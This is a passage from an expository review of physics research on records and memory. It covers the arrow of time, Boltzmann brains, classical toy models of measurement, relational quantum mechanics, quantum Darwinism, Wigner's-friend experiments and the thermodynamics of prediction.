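Ebtekar and Hutter (2024), in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, start from cause and effect instead. They construct simple model universes with deterministic, reversible laws and a suitable random beginning. When microscopic detail is ignored, each system changes only in response to its own past and the systems that act on it. From this they prove that entropy cannot decrease and that nothing can reliably record the future. They define a record as a state that encodes the state of another system at another time, regardless of how that other system behaves in between. A weather diary meets this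 definition, but a forecast does not, because its accuracy depends on how the weather develops. The models rely on a version of the Past Hypothesis because they need a special beginning, and Ebtekar and Hutter caution that they do not settle the question for the real universe.

### Memories of a past that never happened

In a gas left alone for long enough, random motion would eventually produce any arrangement of particles, including a brain with all of your present memories and no corresponding world around it. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. The standard statistical argument implies that your memories are probably false, because a Boltzmann brain, though extremely improbable, is still far more probable than an entire universe that began with even lower entropy.

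*Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) traces the disagreement to a choice about what to take as known. It models the universe's entropy as a random process that follows the same rules forwards and backwards in time. The process does not determine the times at which we should treat the entropy as known when we calculate it at other times.

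Four balls in a box show how much this choice matters. At each step, one ball chosen at random moves to the other half of the box. The table gives the average number of balls in the right half, which is 2 in the long run.

| What we know | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (now) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right half was empty at step 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| The right half has one ball now | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
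| Both | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first row corresponds to the Past Hypothesis, under which the balls become steadily more mixed. The second corresponds to the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, under which we know only the present, and the balls were probably more mixed before it and will probably be more mixed after it. In the third row, the balls become more mixed at first, but they were slightly more mixed one step ago than they are now. Wolpert and Kipper had pointed out that this effect is a problem for attempts to derive the second law from the Past Hypothesis. They expect it to be very small in a universe with so many particles, but they had not calculated its size.

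Wolpert and colleagues argue that the Past Hypothesis and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis make the same kind of assumption, because each fixes the entropy at a single moment. Good statistical practice is to use all the data we trust. We know the universe's present entropy at least as well as its entropy at the Big Bang, so anyone who fixes the entropy at only one moment should choose the present and accept the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Fixing it at both moments can rule out that hypothesis, depending on the values.

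We could also fix the entropy at a low value in the year 1000. Records of the last thousand years would then be reliable, including those of every laboratory test of the laws of physics. But Roman ruins would have come from a random fluctuation.

We cannot establish that records are reliable from the records alone. Wolpert and colleagues call a scientific record reliable if it is the present state of a type 3 memory and has high restricted mutual information with the result of the experiment. This definition relates two times, but a laboratory notebook gives us direct access only to the present. Our trust in the notebook is also circular, because it depends on the second law of thermodynamics, which we believe because of evidence recorded in notebooks. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that we have to assume at some point that our records are reliable.

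Critics of the Boltzmann brain hypothesis say that the argument for it undermines itself, because it uses laws of physics that we learned from records and then implies that those records are unreliable. Wolpert and colleagues agree that this would be a flaw in the argument but deny that it makes the conclusion false. Let A be the claim that our records are reliable and B the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. If P(B | A) is close to 1 and P(A | B) is close to 0, then by Bayes' theorem A must be much less probable than B, so we cannot also assume that A is nearly certain. At least one of these three assumptions is wrong, but we cannot determine which from probability theory alone.

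They also question whether a Boltzmann brain's records must be unreliable. A memory that exchanges energy with its surroundings could have had lower entropy in the past even if the universe as a whole had higher entropy then, and its records could still be accurate.

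## Observers made of classical particles: learning about the past and the future

A picture on a film is informative only if we know something about the film's state before the exposure. Gonda and colleagues work out how much difference such knowledge makes in a model world where the observer and the object both consist of classical particles. The laws are deterministic and every particle always has an exact position and momentum, yet many observers can never find out both. The limits on these observers arise from the particular ways the particles can interact, unlike Wolpert's limits on inference devices, which hold whatever the laws of physics are.

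The model is called nomic toy theory ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) introduced it with one type of observer, and the 2026 paper extends it to several types.

### The parts of the model

An observer in this model is any collection of particles, together with a choice of which feature of their state counts as the record. Gonda and colleagues call this feature the manifest variable. If the observer is a pointer on a scale, for example, the record might be the pointer's position but not its momentum. They consider three cases, in which the record is the observer's whole state, half of it (such as the positions of all its particles), or a feature that never varies.

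The ready state, which is the state of the measuring particles before the interaction, also has three options: fully known, half known or unknown. In a half-known ready state, for example, the positions are all zero but the momenta could be anything.

The observer starts with no information about the object. After they interact, the observer's record may contain information about the object's state before the interaction (retrodiction) or after it (prediction). A measurement is repeatable if a second observer who performs it immediately afterwards is certain to get the same result.

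In symbols, let b be the object's initial state and v the ready state, which lies somewhere in a known range V. The interaction gives the object a final state β(b, v) and the observer a record ε(b, v). Then, for every b and every v in V:

- The observer retrodicts a variable Z if Z(b) = f(ε(b, v)) for some function f.
- The observer predicts Z if Z(β(b, v)) = g(ε(b, v)) for some function g.
- The measurement is repeatable if L(b) = L(β(b, v)), where L is the most detailed variable that the observer retrodicts.

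This is the partition definition of knowledge again, because the laws are deterministic and so each pair (b, v) fixes a whole history. The model also restricts the possible partitions to those the particles can produce by interacting.

### Three positions and three momenta

The smallest example in the 2026 paper has two particles, the object and the observer. Each particle's position and momentum can be 0, 1 or 2, and sums wrap around as on a clock with three hours, so 2 + 2 = 1. The observer's record is its own position, which starts at 0, and its initial momentum m is unknown. If the object starts with position q and momentum p, the following interaction gives the result in the example.

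| | Position | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Object before | q | p |
| Observer before | 0 | m |
| Object after | m − p | q |
| Observer after | q | m |

An observer whose record is 2 can infer that the object's position was 2 and that its momentum is now 2, but learns nothing about the object's initial momentum or its present position. If all combinations of q, p and m are equally likely, the record carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits about the object's initial state and 1.58 bits about its final state. Specifying either state completely would take 3.17 bits, so the observer learns half the information about each.

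This measurement is not repeatable. A second observer would record the object's new position, m − p, which is unrelated to the first record.

### Why measuring disturbs the object

The observer's ignorance of the object's other variable comes from a rule about interactions. In classical mechanics, any two variables have a Poisson bracket. For two variables of a single particle, aq + bp and cq + dp, it is

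{aq + bp, cq + dp} = ad − bc.

For several particles, we add up the brackets for each one. The bracket of a particle's position and momentum is therefore 1, and the bracket of two variables of different particles is 0. Two variables are compatible if their bracket is 0. A set of n particles has 2n independent positions and momenta, and at most n independent variables can be compatible with one another.

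Interactions must preserve these brackets. Suppose an interaction changes the observer's position from a to a + q, so that it records the object's position. The object's momentum and the observer's position belong to different particles, so their bracket must still be 0 after the interaction. But the bracket of p and a + q, calculated in terms of the initial variables, is −1, so the object's momentum cannot stay at p. In Fankhauser and colleagues' example, it becomes p − m, which makes the bracket 0 but disturbs the object by an amount the observer doesn't know.

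The observer could try to get round this by using one particle to measure the object's momentum and then another to measure its position, a case that Fankhauser and colleagues work through. The first measurement shifts the object's position by the first particle's momentum, and the second reduces the object's momentum by the second particle's momentum. Suppose the two particles' unknown momenta are 2 and 1.

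| | Object's position | Object's momentum | First particle's record | Second particle's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between measurements | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the end | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two records correctly show that the object had momentum 1 and position 2 between the measurements. The observer therefore knows the object's exact state at that moment, but not its position at the start or its momentum at the end.

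A third particle could measure the first particle's momentum in advance, so that the observer could correct for the disturbance. But this measurement would shift the first particle's position by the third particle's own unknown momentum. The observer could then work out where the object started, but could no longer learn the object's momentum from the first record. Adding a fourth particle to measure the third would create the same problem again, because the fourth particle's momentum would also be unknown.

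### What each observer can learn

The record, the ready state and the type of learning each have three options, which gives 27 cases. In nine of these, the record never varies, so the observer learns nothing. The table gives the other 18.

| Record | Ready state | Object's past | Object's future | By repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the observer's state | Unknown | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
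| Half the observer's state | Half known | Half | Half | Half |
| Half the observer's state | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| The whole state | Unknown | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| The whole state | Half known | Everything | Everything | Half |
| The whole state | Fully known | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" means the observer can learn any set of compatible variables, which is at most half of the object's independent variables. "Everything" means the observer can learn the object's exact state if the observer is large enough. An observer that records only positions needs two particles to store the position and momentum of one particle.

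The example with two successive measurements illustrates three of the rows. If the record consists of positions and the momenta are unknown, the observer learns the object's initial momentum and its final position, which is half of its state at each time. If all the measuring particles are known to start with zero position and momentum, they don't disturb the object. The two records then give its exact state throughout, and a second observer will find the same values.

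If the record is the observer's whole state, the momenta are unknown beforehand but part of the record at the end. The observer can use their values, 2 and 1, to correct for both disturbances. It then knows that the object started with position 0 and momentum 1 and now has position 2 and momentum 0. But a second observer would find the new values, so this measurement is not repeatable.

An observer with an unknown ready state cannot predict anything. If the object and the observer are single particles with nine states each, they can start in any of 81 joint states. The laws take each of these to a distinct joint state, so all 81 remain possible, and every record can occur with every state of the object. Gonda and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to any theory with reversible laws.

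### Swapping states

Such an observer can still learn about the past by swapping its position and momentum with the object's. The laws of classical mechanics allow this swap, and it works whatever the observer's ready state was. If the observer's whole state is its record, it then knows the object's exact earlier position and momentum. If the record is only the observer's position, it knows only the object's earlier position.

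Nobody can check the result after the swap, because the object no longer has any of the properties the observer recorded. A second observer who repeats the swap will receive the first observer's old state. Gonda and colleagues therefore consider such a measurement unsatisfactory for producing a reliable record of the object's state.

The swap also explains why, in the table, the past is sometimes easier to learn about than the future but never harder. To predict a property, the observer needs it to be present in both the object and the record at the end, whereas retrodicting it requires only that it be in the record.

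A swap can also give the observer knowledge of the future that does not come from its record. If the observer's position was known to be 0 before the swap, the object's position will be 0 afterwards, whatever the record shows. Gonda and colleagues call this non-empirical knowledge. If the ready state is only half known, however, an observer whose whole state is its record can find out the object's exact final state but cannot choose it. In the example with two measurements, the object ended up with position 2 and momentum 0 because of momenta that the observer discovered only afterwards.

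### A complete record and half the answer

An observer whose whole state is its record and whose ready state is half known can learn everything about the past and everything about the future, but it can learn only half the object's variables by repeatable measurement. This limit is the most surprising entry in the table.

To see why, suppose the observer could repeatably learn both the object's position q and its momentum p. A second measurement must find the same position, so the object's final position must be q + x, where x depends only on the known variables of the ready state. If x also depended on the unknown ones, the second result could differ from the first. Similarly, some part of the record must equal p + y, where y depends only on known variables, because otherwise the observer could not work out p.

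After the measurement, the object's position and the record belong to different systems, so their bracket must be 0. But

{q + x, p + y} = {q, p} + {x, y} = 1 + 0 = 1.

The second term is 0 because the known variables of a half-known ready state are compatible with one another. This contradiction rules out learning both q and p, and the same reasoning applies to any other incompatible pair. A more detailed record doesn't help, because the argument holds however much of the observer's state counts as its record.

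If the ready state is fully known, x and y can be the position and momentum of the same measuring particle. Their bracket can then be −1, which removes the contradiction.

In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues wrote that agents with direct access to their own complete state could overcome the limit. The later results show that such agents can overcome it when learning about the past or the future, if the ready state is half known, but not when making repeatable measurements.

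### Spekkens' toy theory

The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier started from this kind of limit, which he called the knowledge-balance principle (*In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*, 2008): when an observer knows as much as possible about a system's present state, the amount it knows equals the amount it doesn't know. Spekkens measures knowledge by the smallest set of yes-or-no questions that would identify the state. His simplest system has four states, so two questions would identify the state, and an observer can know the answer to only one of them. The observer can therefore narrow the state down to two possibilities at best, such as 1 or 2.

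Suppose an observer knows this, then performs a repeatable measurement that distinguishes "1 or 3" from "2 or 4" and gets "1 or 3". The observer can infer that the system was in state 1 before the measurement, which the principle allows because it restricts only knowledge of the present. But the observer can't know that the system is still in state 1, so Spekkens concludes that the measurement must disturb the system in an unknown way, perhaps by exchanging states 1 and 3. Fankhauser and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, deriving the limit on knowledge from the disturbance.

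The limit they derive is stricter than "at most half", since the known variables must also be compatible. Spekkens's *Quasi-quantization* (2014) adopts this condition under the name classical complementarity. The condition gives the same theory as the original principle for two-valued variables, but not for three-valued ones. For example, suppose an observer knows the sum of two particles' positions and the sum of their momenta. These are two of four independent variables, and they reveal nothing about either particle alone, so the observer's knowledge and ignorance are balanced. The bracket of the two sums is 1 + 1 = 2. The sums are compatible only if this equals 0, which it does in two-valued arithmetic but not in three-valued arithmetic.

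Spekkens wanted to show that quantum states could represent incomplete knowledge. His theory reproduces many effects that physicists regard as typical of quantum mechanics, such as the impossibility of copying an unknown state. It does not reproduce the correlations between distant particles that violate Bell inequalities. No theory of local, pre-existing properties can explain those correlations.

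### Where the ignorance comes from

*Is the quantum state real?* (2014) notes that Spekkens assumed his principle rather than deriving it, but suggests that it could arise from a lack of fine control over the system. Gonda and colleagues' model supports this only in part. To obtain Spekkens' limit for repeatable measurements, they have to assume that observers can access half-known ready states but never fully known ones. The model shows how ignorance about the measuring system becomes ignorance about the object, but not why observers are ignorant about the measuring system.

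In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues justified the half-known ready state by saying that the observer can see its own position, and so can limit the measurement to cases where that position is, say, 0. The later paper objects that the position may not be 0, and that the more particles the observer has, the less likely they are to all be in the right place. Its more serious objection is that measuring only if the position is 0 is itself a physical process, which may break the rule about brackets. Gonda and colleagues say that *Toys can't play* (2022), which models physical agents within Spekkens' theory, reaches a similar conclusion.

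Without this justification, the observer's ready state is unknown, and the observer can learn nothing by repeatable measurement. No process in the model can narrow the range of possible ready states, so the initial information has to come from outside the model. Gonda and colleagues suggest the Past Hypothesis as one source, and give sunlight as an example of the resources it makes available to living things. A low-entropy past would explain why ready states are partly known, but it would not explain why they are never fully known.

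The observer must also know which interaction took place. A record of 2 could mean that the object's position was 2 or that its momentum was 2, depending on which the interaction measured. Gonda and colleagues treat this as background knowledge that need not be part of the record. However, they require any earlier information about the object to come from an interaction that the model includes. If background knowledge had to meet the same requirement, the observer would need a record of the interaction, then further background knowledge to interpret that record, and so on. The model therefore gives limits on what a record can add to what an observer already knows, but it does not explain how a physical system could acquire all of its knowledge. It also does not represent the observer's choice of which measurement to make.

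### Beyond linear laws

All interactions in the model are linear, so each final position or momentum is a weighted sum of the initial positions and momenta, plus possibly a constant. The model covers free particles and ideal springs, but not planets attracting each other by gravity. Gonda and colleagues note that linear laws can also describe small deviations from a motion that follows more general laws.

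Theurel (2025), in *The limits of knowledge in classical physics resemble the quantum uncertainty relation*, studies a similar limit without assuming linear laws. His measuring probe starts at a temperature above absolute zero, so its ready state is uncertain because of random thermal motion. In a standard type of measurement, which he first analysed in *Incompatible observables in classical physics* (2021), the imprecision ε and the disturbance η satisfy

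εη ≥ q̄/2, where q̄ = kT/(πf) for an ideal probe.

T is the probe's temperature, f is its natural oscillation frequency before the measurement, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a probe at 300 kelvin that oscillates a thousand times a second, q̄ is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ joule-seconds. That is about ten billion times the corresponding quantum constant, ħ, but still tiny by everyday standards. Measuring the position of a one-gram object to within a micrometre would disturb its velocity by at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second.

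This relation limits a single measurement. Theurel conjectures that a series of measurements cannot exceed the limit either, so an observer who starts with no information can never reduce σ_q σ_p below q̄/2, where σ_q and σ_p are the remaining uncertainties in position and momentum. He proves this for an observer who continuously measures both variables of a particle that is otherwise at rest or unchanging. For more general cases, he shows only that some measurements beyond the limit would lose information on average. Theurel's limit becomes weaker as the probe gets colder, unlike the toy model's fixed limit of half, but it never disappears because no probe can reach absolute zero.

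## Quantum measurement: which systems count as observers

Unlike classical physics, textbook quantum theory does not assign particles exact positions and momenta before they are measured. It has two rules for how a system changes. An isolated system evolves smoothly and reversibly under the Schrödinger equation, while a measured system gives a single random result, with probabilities set by the Born rule. The theory does not specify which physical systems carry out measurements, so it is unclear when to switch from the first rule to the second.

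In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory. The friend applies the second rule and expects one definite result. Wigner, outside, applies the first rule to the whole laboratory, so he describes it as a superposition, or combination, of a state in which she saw one result and a state in which she saw the other. Wigner concluded that the second rule must replace the first before the process reaches an observer, but *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) points out that "observer" is a fuzzy concept.

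### Any physical system

Rovelli's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (1996) has the broadest definition of an observer. Any physical system with more than one possible state can be an observer, and it has information about another system if the two are correlated, even by accident. Facts hold only relative to some system, so the particle in the sealed laboratory has a definite value relative to the friend but not yet relative to Wigner.

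Di Biagio and Rovelli (2025), in *Relative Information, Relative Facts*, express this in terms of mutual information. Suppose a variable A has N possible values and its uncertainty is H_A. The information we have about A, and the information about A relative to another variable B, are

I_A = log N − H_A and I_{A|B} = I_A + I_{A:B},

where I_{A:B} is the mutual information. A is a fact relative to B if I_{A|B} has its maximum value, log N. For example, Robert is equally likely to be at home or in his office, and Mary knows which. We have no information about where he is, but Mary's state has 1 bit of mutual information with his location, which is the maximum for two places. His location is therefore a fact relative to Mary but not relative to us. It would also be a fact relative to his phone, if he never goes anywhere without it.

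The quantum case differs because an interaction elsewhere can remove such a fact. A qubit is a quantum system with a variable Z, whose values are 0 and 1, and an incompatible variable X, whose values are + and −. When X is certain, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose X is certainly + and a system A interacts with the qubit so that A's state copies Z. Z and A now always match, so Z is a fact relative to A. If a third system, B, then copies Z too, Z becomes a fact relative to both. But if B records X instead, all four combinations of Z and A become equally likely. Their mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0, so Z is no longer a fact relative to A, even though B interacted only with the qubit.

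Di Biagio and Rovelli also show that a measurement need not have a sharp beginning or end. In their model, the mutual information between the measured variable and the pointer of the apparatus rises smoothly as sin²(ωt) H_A, where the strength of the interaction sets ω. Halfway through measuring Z, the mutual information is 0.5 bit. If we looked at the pointer then, it would show the correct value half the time and still be in its ready state the other half. The measurement is over when the remaining uncertainty is small enough for our purposes.

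*A quintet of quandaries* (2021) points out that the original definition awkwardly makes any physical correlation a measurement. The physicist Časlav Brukner argued more specifically that qubits are not observers. Two qubits can be in a joint state in which both their Z values and their X values always match. If the whole of the first qubit were an observer, both Z and X of the second would be facts relative to it, but quantum theory does not allow incompatible variables like these to be facts together.

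Di Biagio and Rovelli accept this argument. They now attribute a "perspective" to a set of compatible variables rather than to a whole system. They say an electron's spin in one direction has a perspective but is clearly not an observer. Observers in the usual sense also have features such as a large memory, stable records and the ability to communicate. In *Tractatus Quanticus*, Covoni and Rovelli (2025) likewise treat observers as a special case of things with perspectives. The relational interpretation therefore still places almost no restriction on what facts can be relative to, but its defenders no longer call all of these things observers.

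Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, reject the interpretation as a whole. They find it unclear what exists under it and what rules govern what exists, and they deny that it can explain how observers exchange information. *Information is Physical* (2022) proposes "cross-perspective links" to explain this exchange. Under this proposal, an observer's physical variables store everything it knows, so another observer can learn what it knows by measuring them.

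### Machines with memories

Hugh Everett, whose work in the 1950s led to the many-worlds interpretation, used only the first rule and modelled observers as automata with memories. Suppose such a machine measures Z twice on a qubit whose X is certainly +. The result is a superposition of two branches, one where the qubit is 0 and the memory contains "0, 0", and one where the qubit is 1 and the memory contains "1, 1". The two recorded results agree in each branch, so the machine always has a record of a repeatable measurement with a definite result. Everett could therefore describe what observers remember without a separate rule for measurement.

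The machine can compare its two results only because it still has the first one when it obtains the second. *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* adds a similar requirement to Rovelli's interpretation. An observer must record outcomes, retain the records and be able to relate them as parts of a single history. A lone qubit can record an outcome but has no memory in which to keep it while recording the next. Quantum theory does not determine which part of a larger system is the memory, so the modeller has to choose, as with the record in the classical toy theory. The same person may count as an observer in one series of interactions and not in another, depending on whether her records of them fit together.

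### Four copies of a qubit

Quantum Darwinism, developed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, concerns what many observers can independently find out about a system. It requires that many parts of the environment each hold a copy of the same information about the system.

In a simple example, the system is a qubit whose X is certainly +, and the environment is four more qubits, all with Z equal to 0. A circuit flips each of these four if the system's Z is 1. This leaves the five qubits in a superposition of all having Z equal to 0 and all having Z equal to 1.

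The quantum mutual information between the system S and a fragment F of the environment is

I(S : F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S, F),

where H is the quantum version of entropy. The five qubits together have an entropy of 0, because we know their joint state exactly. Any smaller group of them has an entropy of 1 bit, because on its own it is equally likely to be all 0s or all 1s.

| Environment qubits in F | H(S) | H(F) | H(S, F) | I(S : F) |
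|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

One environment qubit already reveals the system's Z value, and a second or third adds no information. This flat stretch is called the redundancy plateau. Four people could each read a different environment qubit and agree about the system without disturbing it. The extra bit in the last row comes from purely quantum correlations, which nobody can detect without access to all five qubits.

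Having more than one copy also determines which variable the environment has recorded. With only one copy, the system and copy qubits would be in the state from Brukner's argument, and the copy would be correlated as strongly with the system's X as with its Z. With two or more, each copy still matches the system's Z but has no correlation with its X.

The plateau can survive the imperfections of real copies. Suppose each fragment is wrong one time in ten, like the Greenwich dial, and the errors are independent. One fragment then provides 0.53 bit about the system, two provide 0.74, three provide 0.86 and five provide 0.96, so further fragments add little. If all the fragments share the same errors, however, reading more than one doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further.

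### Dinosaurs and present correlations

Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that the existing definitions of quantum Darwinism cannot define a record of the past. Of the three he reviews, one requires a redundancy plateau, and the other two require the system and its environment to have a joint state of a particular form. All three depend only on the state at a single time, so they concern what the environment reveals about the system at that time. A record of the past must reveal something about an earlier time, as a fossil shows that dinosaurs once existed.

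He illustrates the problem by adding another device to the circuit, which resets the system to a fixed state after the four qubits have copied its Z value. The system's state then no longer depends on its earlier value, so its mutual information with the four qubits is 0 and the circuit no longer meets any of the three definitions. Yet each of the four qubits still holds the Z value the system had before the reset.

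Strasberg's replacement, past redundancy, compares two times. Let X now stand for an event at an earlier time, such as the qubit's having had Z equal to 0 or 1, and let R_F be the results of reading a fragment F of the environment now. The records are redundant if

I(X : R_F) ≈ H(X)

for every fragment that is large enough to be informative but still much smaller than the whole environment. This is ordinary mutual information between events and readings, so it can never exceed H(X). In the circuit it is 1 bit for any number of the four qubits, before and after the reset.

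A quantum system may not have had a definite value at the earlier time. Suppose a qubit's X is certainly +. A later measurement of X gives + every time if nothing records Z in between, but only half the time if something does. So when nothing records Z, we get the wrong answer if we assume that Z was either 0 or 1 and add up the probabilities for each. Strasberg proves that a redundancy plateau limits the size of this error. When there are many independent records of a past event, we can treat it, to a good approximation, as having either happened or not.

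Past redundancy can also last much longer than quantum Darwinism. Strasberg simulates an experiment from Serge Haroche's laboratory in which a stream of atoms passes through a cavity that traps microwave light. The cavity starts in a superposition of containing no photons and containing two. As any photons gradually leak out, a group of eight atoms can carry nearly all the available information about the cavity's current state. That information falls to zero as the cavity empties, but the atoms' information about the initial number of photons stays constant once the last of the eight has passed through.

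Past redundancy also does not require the environment to keep copying the system. A photodetector that absorbs a photon produces a large electrical signal, but the photon no longer exists. Fossils are an even clearer case. Palaeontologists recover somewhere between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals, but a single skeleton contains a great deal of evidence about the animal. Strasberg suggests that some events create many records because of the events' size, without repeated copying.

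### Redundant but unreadable

Strasberg adds that redundant information is not always accessible. Light scattered from an object is the standard example of quantum Darwinism, but the main calculations assume that the object, and the distance between its possible positions, are much smaller than the wavelength of the light. For visible light, this means an object smaller than a virus. Many photons then carry the same information about the object's position, but they carry it in their phase, the point each light wave has reached in its cycle. These phase differences are far too small for a human eye to detect. Larger objects also affect the brightness and colour of the light, which people can see.

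This is the same problem as Flint's rock in orbit, which carries traces of human affairs that nobody can read. A thousand such rocks would make the information redundant but no easier to read. Past redundancy partly addresses this problem because it requires us to specify how we read each fragment, but it still allows readings that no person or instrument could actually make.

### Observers who can describe what they found

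The ideal observer in *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* must be able to use language as well as keep records. A language here is a set of symbols with rules for combining them into sentences and interpreting those sentences. A meaningful sentence must rule out some possible states of affairs. The observer needs language because physicists have to report experiments in ordinary statements such as "the detector clicked". The dissertation proposes as a principle that these statements obey ordinary logic and have definite answers for every observer, even before the observers communicate.

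It compares this principle to the law that forbids perpetual motion machines. The principle forbids an observer that operates entirely under the first rule, as Everett's automata do. In relational quantum mechanics, by contrast, the friend's result can be a fact for her before it is a fact for Wigner.

### A friend on a quantum computer

Physicists have turned Wigner's thought experiment into a test with measurable results. In Alice's laboratory, Charlie, who plays the friend, measures one of two entangled particles. Bob measures the other elsewhere. Alice then either asks Charlie for his result, or reverses his measurement and measures the particle herself. Reversing the measurement erases Charlie's memory of the result.

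The test rests on two assumptions, together called Local Friendliness. The first is that every observed event is an absolute fact, not just a fact relative to someone. The second is that a free choice is correlated only with events it could influence without a faster-than-light signal. These assumptions imply that a certain combination of Alice's and Bob's results cannot exceed 0, but quantum theory allows it to reach 0.83.

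If the result exceeds 0, either one of the assumptions is false or Charlie was not an observer. In the first experiments, Charlie was a property of a photon, so it was easy to conclude that he was not an observer. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) replaced the photon with simple agents on an IBM quantum computer.

| Agent | What it does with its first result | Value obtained |
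|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Sets another qubit to match | 0.465 |
| Guessing | Predicts the result of a second measurement | 0.435 |
| Betting | Chooses how much to bet on a second measurement | 0.306 |

The guessing agent was right 71.5 per cent of the time, and the best possible rate was 75 per cent. The experimenters had worked out the rules for both the guessing and betting agents in advance. Anyone who thinks storing a result and acting on it is enough for observation therefore has some reason to reject Local Friendliness. But all the qubits were on one device, and a conclusive test of the longest circuit would need Alice and Bob to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. The more complex agents also gave lower values. Laux and Cavalcanti say hardware noise can explain this, though their data do not rule out an effect of the agents' complexity.

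Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2023), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, propose a friend that more people would accept as an observer: a human-level AI running on a quantum computer. They call it QUALL-E. Their theorem shows that six assumptions cannot all be true, which *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) lists in plain terms:

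- A free choice is correlated only with events that it could influence without faster-than-light signals.
- Thoughts depend on physical processes in a limited region of space and time.
- My own communicable thoughts are absolutely real.
- Anyone who displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine has thoughts, and those they communicate are as real as mine.
- Human-level AI can run on a digital computer.
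- Very large and fast quantum computers are possible.

Laux and Cavalcanti note that AI has advanced remarkably since this proposal, but that quantum computers are still far from what it requires. To reverse QUALL-E's measurement, Alice would also have to control every copy of its result, so no copies could spread into the surroundings for other people to read. Anyone who thinks an observation requires redundant records in the wider environment could therefore deny that QUALL-E observed anything in the runs Alice reversed.

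Kent (2023) argues in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* that the theorem needs a further assumption that rules out different numbers of thoughtful agents in different phases of the experiment. He also questions whether human-level ability is the right criterion. In his view, the reasons for treating a friend's thoughts as real may hold only if the friend is conscious.

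## A driven system that tracks a signal: when stored information is predictive

The surroundings of a molecule in a living cell keep changing. Each change pushes the molecule into a new state, which carries some information about that change. If successive changes are related, the state also carries information about the next one.

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, use this to define prediction for any physical system driven by a changing signal. Let xₜ be the signal at step t and sₜ the system's state once it has responded. The system's memory and predictive power are

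I_mem = I(sₜ; xₜ) and I_pred = I(sₜ; xₜ₊₁).

Memory is the mutual information between the system's state and the present signal, and predictive power is the mutual information between that state and the next signal. Unlike Wolpert's weak inference, these definitions don't require anyone to ask the system a question. The lunar rock therefore predicts sunlight. The Sun shines on it for about two weeks at a time, so if the rock is hot now, it will probably still be in sunlight a minute later.

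### The cost of useless memory

Still and colleagues call the difference between memory and predictive power "useless nostalgia". They proved that it equals the work the system wastes, on average, as the signal changes:

W_diss = kT (I_mem − I_pred),

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in nats.

The proof is short. When the signal changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁, the system stays in state sₜ for a moment, but its energy changes because the energy depends on both the state and the signal. The average change in energy is the work done on the system. Some of that work raises the system's free energy, which someone could in principle recover as work later, and the rest is wasted. The average free energy is

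F = E − kT H(s | x),

where E is the average energy and H(s | x) is the remaining uncertainty about the state for someone who knows the signal. Subtracting the change in free energy from the work cancels the energy terms and leaves

W_diss = kT [H(sₜ | xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ | xₜ)].

Each of these uncertainties equals H(sₜ) minus the mutual information between the state and the signal. H(sₜ) is the same before and after the change, so it also cancels, leaving kT (I_mem − I_pred).

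For example, suppose a signal is either 0 or 1, flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and the system copies it perfectly. The copy has 1 bit of memory. It matches the signal's next value nine times in ten, like the Greenwich dial, so its predictive power is 0.53 bit. The other 0.47 bit is nostalgia, which corresponds to 0.47 × 0.693 = 0.33 kT of dissipated work per step.

The system also loses energy when it settles into a new state. Suppose its energy is 10 kT lower when it matches the signal, which is enough to make the copy almost perfect. The signal flips on average once in ten steps, and each flip raises the energy by 10 kT, so the signal does an average of 1 kT of work per step, all of which eventually leaves as heat. Nostalgia accounts for 0.33 kT of this and settling for the other 0.67 kT. If the signal flips only once in a thousand steps, nostalgia accounts for about 77 per cent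 of the loss. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated that in their models nostalgia accounts for all of the loss when the signal changes slowly enough.

Still and colleagues conclude that any system that has a memory and operates as efficiently as possible must be predictive. The memory condition is needed because a system that ignores the signal also has no nostalgia. They suggest that evolution favours efficient molecules and therefore predictive ones, but the saving may be small. For example, 0.33 kT is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 20 kT that kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, obtains from each molecule of its fuel. Their evidence that some molecular machines are nearly 100 per cent efficient is about energy, not how much those machines remember or predict. *On the thermodynamics of prediction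 under dissipative adaptation* (2020) also compares the argument with simulations in which driven matter organised itself into states with a history of reliably dissipating work. Physics alone may not favour prediction where nothing rewards efficiency.

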